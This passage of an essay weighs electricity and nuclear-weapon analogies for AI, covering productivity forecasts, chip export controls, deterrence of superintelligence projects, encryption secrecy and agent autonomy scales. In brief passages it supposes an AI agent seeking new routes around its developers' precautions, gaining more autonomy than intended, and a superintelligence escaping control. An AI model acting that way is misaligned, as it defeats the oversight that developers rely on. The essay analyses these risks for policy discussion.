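| **20%** | 2.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| **40%** | 5.8% | 10.8% | 20% |

The largest figure is 30 times Acemoglu's, and it is a little low because the formula is accurate only for small changes. If costs fall by 20%, the same resources produce 25% more, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

The share of tasks now looks like the most outdated input. Acemoglu's 23% came from systems that recognise images, while AI agents in 2026 can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The saving is harder to update. The early experiments that Baily and colleagues list include one in which AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive and another in which it let programmers finish a task almost 56% faster. But a saving on one task can easily disappear while the work waits for somebody to approve it.

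A larger problem is that the formula covers only existing tasks that become cheaper. A product that nobody makes yet has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimated gain. For example, suppose that power made up 3% of a factory's costs in 1890 and that an electric motor cut the cost of power by a third. The formula gives a gain of 1%, which is reasonable for an owner who only replaces the steam engine. But the formula leaves out the savings in labour, buildings and materials from rearranging the factory, as well as the refrigerators and radios that factories later made.

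Faster research is missing for a similar reason. If research makes up 3% of the economy and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the formula gives a single gain of 0.9%. But suppose laboratories keep spending the same amount and make more discoveries, which adds 0.3 percentage points to growth every year. After 30 years, the economy would be about 9% larger than otherwise.

Acemoglu knew about these omissions. He thought AI was unlikely to transform science within the ten years of his forecast, which runs to about 2034, and he warned that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, could add to measured output while making people worse off. His judgment about science looks much weaker after the mathematical results of 2026. But a proof does not raise productivity until somebody finds a use for it, so his forecast could still be close.

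### Building data centres and using AI

AI has already affected American economic growth, mostly through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The gain is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $70 buys foreign chips, only $30 counts as American production. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

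This is close to Acemoglu's 0.66%, but Furman's gain comes from spending, and much of it would disappear if the construction stopped. Acemoglu's gain comes from using AI and would last. In the history of electricity, Furman's figure corresponds to the wages of the people who built the power stations, and Acemoglu's to the cheaper goods from the factories those stations supplied. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI so far "debatable and not large".

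*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more optimistic and saw the start of a "harvest phase", after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson helped to develop the idea of a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology makes productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the work. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity drops by 10% because the statistics do not count the new design as a product. If the redesign later lets the 100 workers make 120 units a day, productivity jumps.

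The J-curve is David's factory story drawn as a graph, and it has the same weakness as evidence. A period of poor productivity fits the early part of the curve, but it also fits a technology that will never raise productivity much. One good year is weak evidence too, since productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Whether AI is "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. Narayanan agreed that people should take AI seriously but expected the change to take decades.

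Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster progress in the early stages does little to speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

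The guide also separates deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a feature in a moment by switching it on for its customers, but the feature diffuses only when people use it for something that matters. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

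The original essay made the same point with a survey from August 2024, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of that time, output per hour rose by 0.125% to 0.875%. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which quotes these figures, objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies that build AI into their own software and probably misses the heaviest users. This criticism is fair, and it is stronger now that AI agents can work for hours after a single request.

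The critical essay also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer that AI is like earlier technologies from the claim that its effects will be gradual. A slow change can still be unlike any before it. How fast a hospital adopts AI depends largely on the hospital, so it is poor evidence about what AI is. The essay doubts that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, because earlier technologies helped people to think or to act on their thoughts, while AI does some of the thinking. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* raises the worry that workers may have nowhere to go. When machines replaced muscles, people could move to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what they would do if machines took over that work too.

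Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly about how long the change takes, so it could be right even if the argument from jobs is right about the end result. The essay concedes that they may be "completely right about diffusion". A government that accepts both would have to prepare for a larger change than electrification, but would have decades to do it.

The two have kept their view of the bottlenecks as AI has improved. In September 2026, Narayanan pointed out that AI wrote nearly all the code at many software teams, yet those teams still needed engineers and shipped products only moderately faster. He predicts that AI will take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the hard-to-define work between tasks. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that people and organisations limit the pace of change more than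 AI's abilities do. They also announced a research organisation to study those limits.

The prediction about work between tasks already has a partial exception. In Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an agent did much of the manager's work. Few offices have goals as exact as a computer-checked proof, so the exception may stay narrow for some time.

### Faster progress in the laboratory

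OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, records how the company's models had improved since 2022. It uses pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token, or piece of text, in material it has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

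Because the loss is a logarithm, these differences are larger than they look. If it is a natural logarithm, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, the number is about 2.1.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown. If each doubling of computing power removes 3% of the loss that better prediction could still remove, then starting from 100 points, the first doubling removes 3 points and the tenth only about 2.3, although the tenth adds 512 times as much computing power as the first.

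The seven-fold figure does not mean that AI became useful seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, even though later stages of training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. The commentary also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

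Even if the figure were completely reliable, most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold, because they expect slow effects however fast AI improves. A falling loss in OpenAI's laboratory does not change a hospital's rules. But it is evidence against the view that effects will be slow because AI will soon stop improving, and it makes forecasts based on the tools of 2023 less useful.

Faster AI progress would threaten Narayanan and Kapoor's view more if AI itself produced it, because an AI company can use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. They grant that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. They still expect obstacles outside the laboratory to limit what such a system could do.

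The evidence so far shows that AI is contributing to its own progress but has not set off runaway growth. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports METR's finding that, as of October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The essay adds that some researchers attribute more of the speedup to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing. OpenAI attributes its own acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

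Electricity also contributed to its own progress, since electric machines helped make better generators, but people still had to design each generator. If AI came to design its own successors without human involvement, the history of electricity would offer no precedent for how fast AI could improve.

### Electricity and armies

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the electricity analogy to military power in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that theories of military innovation concentrate too much on single inventions, such as the aircraft carrier and the nuclear weapon. They also argue that a general-purpose technology such as electricity, their main case, changes armies more broadly and more slowly, with much of its effect coming through the civilian economy.

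Electricity had direct military uses, such as searchlights, field telephones and radio, but its indirect uses mattered at least as much. Making aluminium takes a great deal of electric power, and in the Second World War the new dams on the Columbia River powered smelters that produced aluminium for American aircraft.

Ding and Dafoe argue that the advantage goes to countries whose industries use the technology well, which may not include the country that invented it. If this is true of AI, a state with the best model could fall behind a rival with more engineers, better data and more firms that know how to use models. A government that accepted the argument would spend more on training people and wide adoption, while one that thought of AI as a bomb would concentrate on building the most powerful system first.

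Project Maven gives the argument some support, since the Pentagon began it in 2017, largely to analyse drone video, nine years before its large-scale use in the war on Iran. Hacking fits the argument less well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than the company's previous model, even though Moonshot tried to limit that skill. An army that downloads such a model gets much of the improvement at once, without building new dams or factories. So AI may change war slowly overall but quickly in the parts that consist mainly of software.

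### Who decides what electricity does

Electricity has no single user, unlike a pencil or a gun. "Humans decide" is still true of it, in the sense that people chose to build each power station, wire each house and buy each motor. But nobody may have chosen the combined effect of these millions of decisions.

Investment in AI is already raising costs for people and businesses that had no part in the decision to invest. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that six large AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025. Their demand has pushed up costs, which are now raising the prices of consumer electronics. Brainard adds that heavy investment in AI makes borrowing more expensive for other industries and crowds out some of their projects. As a result, a family may pay more for a laptop, and a manufacturer may be unable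 to afford a loan.

Competition can even produce a result that nobody involved wants. Suppose two rival law firms can each use AI to file many more documents, at a cost of 1. A firm that does this alone wins business worth 3 from its rival, so it gains 2 and the rival loses 3. If both do it, neither wins any business from the other and each loses 1. Each firm does better by using AI whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't use it, the firm gains 2 instead of nothing, and if the rival does, the firm loses 1 instead of 3. So both use it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Narayanan and Kapoor think something like this is happening in legal services and scientific research, where productivity gains feed an arms race that brings society little value.

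People can also do less than would benefit them all. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg warned that the makers of a general-purpose technology and the industries that could use it may each wait for the other to invest, so that invention comes too little and too late.

Narayanan says that people have a lot of collective agency over how AI changes the economy. But they can make a collective decision only through an institution, such as a legislature, a regulator or a professional body. The law firms in the example could escape their trap if a court limited the number of documents. With electricity, governments set safety standards and regulated power companies' prices, but only after decades of private construction, and they never tried to approve each use.

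AI developers also have more influence over the combined effect of everyone's use than power companies do. A power company supplies the same current to every customer and has no say in whether they use it to bake bread or print a newspaper. A developer trains its model to refuse some requests and answer others in a particular style, and one change can alter the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. Narayanan worries that researchers' ideas will become more alike over time because everyone consults the same few models, an outcome that no researcher, and probably no developer, would have chosen.

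## The nuclear bomb: AI as a decisive and catastrophic weapon

Electricity changed armies slowly, through industry, but the atomic bomb changed the balance of power within days in August 1945. People who compare AI with the bomb expect AI to decide wars, and a single attack or failure to kill on an enormous scale. They also tend to assume that AI, like nuclear weapons, will be held by only a few states and will do nothing until a leader orders its use.

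People have drawn opposite policies from the comparison. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes a US congressional commission's November 2024 proposal for an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had proposed that an outside body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, inspect anyone trying to build superintelligence.

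Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that the nuclear bomb requires a particular kind of politics. Some designs leave people a choice. Robert Moses, for example, could have built his low bridges on Long Island higher and still had his parkways. A state with nuclear weapons has no such choice, in Winner's view, because the weapons are so lethal that it must keep them under a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command. He adds that a democracy has to stop this kind of command from spreading to the rest of its government.

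History supports Winner only roughly. An American president alone can order a nuclear strike, but in the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. A government may therefore give up some central control even over nuclear weapons to make sure they can be used when needed.

Winner's reasoning applies to AI only if one copy of a model could do damage on the scale of a nuclear bomb. A chatbot that helps with homework doesn't need a chain of command, but the case for one is stronger if a model could help someone design a new pathogen. Even then, a chain of command can control a bomb because the bomb isn't used until someone gives the order, whereas an AI agent acts during a task without an order before each step.

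### Hatz's review of nuclear lessons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", and added others from their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to military AI.

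The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** How scientists and governments dealt with nuclear technology between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control.
- **International security.** How rival states race, deter each other and limit the spread of a dangerous technology.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Whether AI needs its own IAEA or arms control treaties.
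- **Domestic safety regulation.** How governments license nuclear power stations, investigate incidents and decide who pays for an accident.

The last group is the most optimistic, probably because it compares AI with nuclear power rather than the bomb. Governments want their power stations to keep running safely, but they hope never to use their bombs. People who cite "the nuclear analogy" in favour of licensing AI developers are usually comparing AI with a reactor.

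Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. Nuclear history supplies concepts for analysing rivalry, warnings about policies that failed, and precedents that make bold proposals easier to discuss. One of the works, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the theory of arms races with that of patent races, and its argument does not require AI to physically resemble a bomb. It finds that spending on safety can increase the total risk. For example, if safety research halves the risk of any system, a developer that would have waited until the risk fell to 10% may instead release a less mature system whose risk the research cuts from 24% to 12%.

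All 43 works that Hatz selected draw lessons from nuclear history, and scholars who thought the exercise worthless had little reason to write one. The review can therefore show how researchers use the comparison, but not whether they would have had the same ideas without it. A comparison also requires much less similarity to suggest ideas than to predict what will happen.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons came within a year of Hiroshima. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that inspection alone would not work, because a country preparing to make bombs would use many of the same mines and plants as one that only wanted electricity. The committee proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would not have to guess what a government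 intended, since any large plant the authority did not run would be a violation.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that violators should face punishment and that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

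The order of the steps mattered because, if the agreement had collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have given up its chance to learn. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. They infer that a rival will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in another country's lead.

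This inference does well on Bartha's two conditions for a good analogy. In the nuclear case, the American lead is clearly connected to the Soviet refusal. The same connection could hold for AI, because it depends on rivalry between states rather than on anything special about uranium. AI makes the problem worse in one way, because a state that promised to delete a powerful model could keep a copy on a few hard drives, which are far easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

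But the United States had a monopoly in 1946, and no country has one in AI. China has strong models of its own, such as Moonshot's, so it would have less reason than Stalin did to fear that an agreement would leave it with nothing. It might also have less reason to sign, since it could hope to win the AI race.

The Baruch Plan is also a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the plan is among the works Hatz reviewed, blame its failure on Cold War tension, concern about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. With only one case, researchers can't test whether the plan would have succeeded if one of these had been absent.

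States later agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. On this account, the great powers are unlikely to agree to limit AI until each believes restraint is in its own interest.

### Chips as fissile material

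A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make. Inspectors therefore concentrate on these materials, since knowledge of how bombs work spread long ago. Some researchers want governments to treat the advanced chips used to train AI models in the same way. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose argument Hatz summarises, argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They admit that the comparison is limited, because chips give off no radiation and so are harder to detect, and because a developer can release a model's trained weights to people who never had the chips to train it.

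The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the chips in a third country's data centre and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says a rule issued in November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions in this way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power remotely fell outside its export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

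Under the new rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold is:

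12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

This matches the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one training run over several buildings. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer.

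Nuclear inspectors can do much of their work by tracking where uranium is, because it can't be used remotely. AI chips can be rented over the internet, so officials who control them must also find out who is using them. These controls therefore depend on the records that data centres keep about their customers and their customers' owners, much as rules against money laundering depend on bank records.

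### Amodei and Huang on selling chips to China

In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). According to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO Turns Heads With Nvidia Critique* (2026), he extended the analogy to include bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

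Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the nuclear comparison "lunacy" when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to him, and "stupid" in a talk at Stanford. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he argued that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips used for both video games and AI, and that he recommends them to his own children but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

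Each man had a different feature of the bomb in mind. Amodei meant the power a technology can give a hostile government, and his joke about Boeing implies that the seller's profit is trivial by comparison. Huang meant that nobody should own an atomic bomb, whereas ordinary people use GPUs every day without hurting anyone. Both are right about the feature they chose, but a GPU's harmlessness in a gaming computer is poor evidence about what a government could do with 100,000 GPUs in a data centre. A Tom's Hardware reader commented that a single GPU is like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory. This is a better comparison than Amodei's, because chips produce models as a factory produces bombs.

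Patel tried to improve the analogy again by comparing computing power to enriched uranium. Huang's best reply was that China can make chips itself. Controls on uranium and plutonium work because a state with neither has no substitute. Patel said that a leading Chinese chip, Huawei's 910C, has only a third to a half of the H200's performance, and Huang answered that Chinese companies simply use more of them. If they can, chip controls make training more expensive but don't prevent it.

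Patel also said his argument did not depend on a threshold, because any additional computing power helps. Uranium does have a threshold, since a chain reaction dies out below a certain mass. A state just short of that mass has no bomb, while a developer with 10% fewer chips has a slightly worse model or finishes a little later. Chip controls therefore mostly slow a developer down. Patel thought this delay was valuable because American companies could use it to fix their software before China had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding weaknesses.

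Huang objected that the same logic would apply to electricity. He is right that needing something to make a weapon is not enough reason to restrict it, since enriching uranium takes electricity and nobody proposes to ban electricity sales. A control works best when few suppliers make the input and few people need it for anything else. Advanced chips have few suppliers, but many people need them for other purposes.

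American policy fits neither Amodei's view nor Huang's. NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* reports that the US government approved H200 sales to China in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. No government would sell North Korea a nuclear bomb on those terms, and governments don't usually demand a quarter of the proceeds from a harmless consumer product.

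Both men have money at stake, since Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's competes with Chinese companies that want them. Huang has also used nuclear comparisons when they suited him. According to TechSpot, he likened the AI race to the Manhattan Project in an interview with Joe Rogan.

### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Quartz describes Amodei's view that AI is so great a prize that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. A proposal from 2025 would use threats from outside instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). They model it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Their reasoning has four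 steps:

1. A state begins a project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals expect a disaster whether or not it succeeds. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the system may kill everyone.
3. The rivals can sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could go on to attack power supplies or bomb data centres.
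4. Every state can foresee this, so none begins such a project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this stand-off already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities. Semafor reports that experts at the research organisation RAND called their assumptions optimistic. Cloud computing can spread a project over many sites, so there may be no single place to attack. Rivals would also struggle to tell how far a project had got. Countries have often misjudged their rivals' nuclear programmes, and software is easier to hide.

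MAIM also threatens a much smaller penalty than nuclear deterrence does. Suppose a state gains G if it gets away with a forbidden act and loses C if its rivals respond, which they do with probability m. The threat deters the state only if:

m > G / (G + C)

Let G be 100 in both cases. A nuclear attacker that provokes retaliation may lose its whole country, so let C be 10,000. The threat then works if the chance of retaliation is above about 1%. A state whose AI project is sabotaged loses mainly the project, so let C be 20. The chance of successful sabotage must then be above 83%. The numbers are invented, but they show why doubts about detection weaken MAIM much more than they weaken nuclear deterrence. Rivals could threaten something worse than sabotage, but that would increase the risk of war.

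Timing is a further problem. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to happen before an AI project succeeds, when the evidence is still uncertain. Sabotage is therefore more like Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The raid destroyed the reactor, but some historians think it led Saddam Hussein to put more effort into a secret weapons programme. An AI developer with backup copies of its model could also resume work once it found other chips.

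### Where AI and nuclear weapons differ

Civilian use makes AI harder to restrict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries have nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check compliance partly by measuring uranium enrichment. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. AI is a general-purpose technology, and no such number separates a model that repairs software from one that attacks it. Hickey, another researcher in Hatz's review, therefore thinks AI treaties will first need technical ways to make permitted and forbidden systems distinguishable.

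Copying weakens any policy that relies on keeping the number of holders small. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as soon as they would notice a missing bomb. The thief can also run as many copies as they have chips for, while stealing a bomb yields only one. Makrehchi concludes that the rules for AI must work at "software speed", and that arms control treaties may be too slow.

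In the United States, the government owned the bomb from the start, and a 1946 law gave it a monopoly on fissile material. The leading AI models, however, are built by private companies, so officials often learn about a new capability from the developer. This difference may be shrinking, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The article reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several of them.

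Detection is a problem for treaties, chip controls and MAIM. In September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test days after the explosion. Training a dangerous model leaves no such debris, and although satellites can photograph a large data centre, the photographs don't show what the chips inside are calculating. Baker (2023), also in Hatz's review, is more hopeful and argues that detection could work if inspectors concentrated on chips and researchers developed the necessary methods in advance.

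Finally, people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while the worst harms predicted from AI have not happened yet. Critics of an IAEA for AI often mention this difference, but it may matter less than they think. Governments agreed about the danger of the bomb in 1946, but the Baruch Plan still failed because neither superpower trusted the other to keep its promises.

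### Secrecy and the weaknesses in encryption

In 1939, before any nuclear bomb existed, Leo Szilard began urging his fellow physicists not to publish their research on fission. Hatz reports that Grace judged his efforts to have had limited or ambiguous success. Ord is more sceptical about secrecy, because Soviet spies obtained key ideas even from the closely guarded laboratory at Los Alamos.

A similar dispute about AI became public in December 2026. AI companies had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

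On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they defended continued testing, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took as apparent confirmation that the tests were ongoing.

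The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Goldwasser supports caution about disclosing a dangerous discovery but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

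Nuclear history partly supports both sides. Spies stole bomb designs from Los Alamos, so the fear of theft is justified, and a mathematical method is even easier to steal. But the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, who would probably have built a bomb later without the spies' help. Likewise, a pause in American laboratories would not stop Chinese mathematicians from finding the same weaknesses.

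Nuclear secrets had to last indefinitely because no government could make its cities immune to atomic bombs. People can repair encryption, though, so its weaknesses will matter much less once everyone has moved to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Secrecy can help by giving everyone else time to move, but it can't be complete. People need a reason to hurry, and any warning also tells attackers there is something to find.

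Old messages are harder to protect, because a spy can record them now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Let x be the number of years a message must stay private, y the years needed to change the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break the old kind. Some messages will be exposed if:

x + y > z

If a hospital must keep its records private for ten years and needs one year to switch to new encryption, the old encryption has to hold for 11 years, which is seven years longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted.

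### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Deterrence and a chain of command restrain people who might choose to cause harm, but the physicists who developed the bomb also feared an accidental catastrophe. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might make the air so hot that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion would release more energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world.

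The reaction could sustain itself only if fusion released energy faster than the burning air lost it, mainly as radiation. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They found that the losses exceeded the gains even on assumptions that favoured ignition, but still recommended further work.

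Physicists were right about the air, but they made a serious mistake with a later bomb. In 1954 they expected the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, because they assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would hardly react. It reacted, and the yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times what they expected. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Officials had ordered the test without intending an explosion that large.

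If a nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, people would have chosen to run the test but not to start the fire. Ignition is therefore a better comparison than a missile launch for AI disasters that no user intends. But an AI agent can choose its actions in response to its developers' precautions, whereas nitrogen follows the same physical laws whatever physicists do. Once the physicists had a correct calculation, they could rely on it for every later test of the same kind. If AI developers block one route to an agent's goal, the agent may look for another, and the developers would then need a new calculation for a route they might not have thought of.

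## What happens to the analogies when AI acts on its own

In all four analogies, a person chooses what to do with the tool. An AI agent makes some of those choices itself, and how many depends on how people have set it up. An analogy can therefore fit a system well in one setup and badly in another.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers began grading machines by how much they do without a person long before chatbots existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

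| Level | User's role | How the request gets done |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request |
| **2** | Collaborator | They divide up a plan that the user can edit, and the user can take over at any time |
| **3** | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and comments |
| **4** | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, or for approval of important steps |
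| **5** | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

The pencil analogy fits level 1 but not level 2, where the agent does a share of the work on its own. The gun analogy fails at level 3, because the agent now does the aiming and the user only comments. The bomb analogy still fits level 4, where the user is an approver, like a leader who orders a launch. But it fits only if the agent recognises which steps are important enough to need an order and the approver actually reads the requests. It fails at level 5, where there are no orders to give. The electricity analogy is mainly a claim about the economy, and AI could spread through every industry at any of the five levels. As an account of who decides, though, it also fails at level 3, because the current in a wire doesn't plan anything.

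Feng and colleagues keep the model, the software it can use and the computer it runs on the same at every level of autonomy. Developers can therefore choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, they could let an agent that can use only a calculator run all day without supervision, but have a far more capable one stop to ask before every step.

The scale has two important limits. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so even an agent at level 1 may have no person directing it. They also define autonomy by what the designer intended, but an agent may end up with more autonomy than anyone intended.

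*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of AI agents, each scored from 0 to 5. The others are efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how far it can break a goal into smaller ones and balance them) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do).

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
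|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **ChatGPT-3.5** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to other software** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
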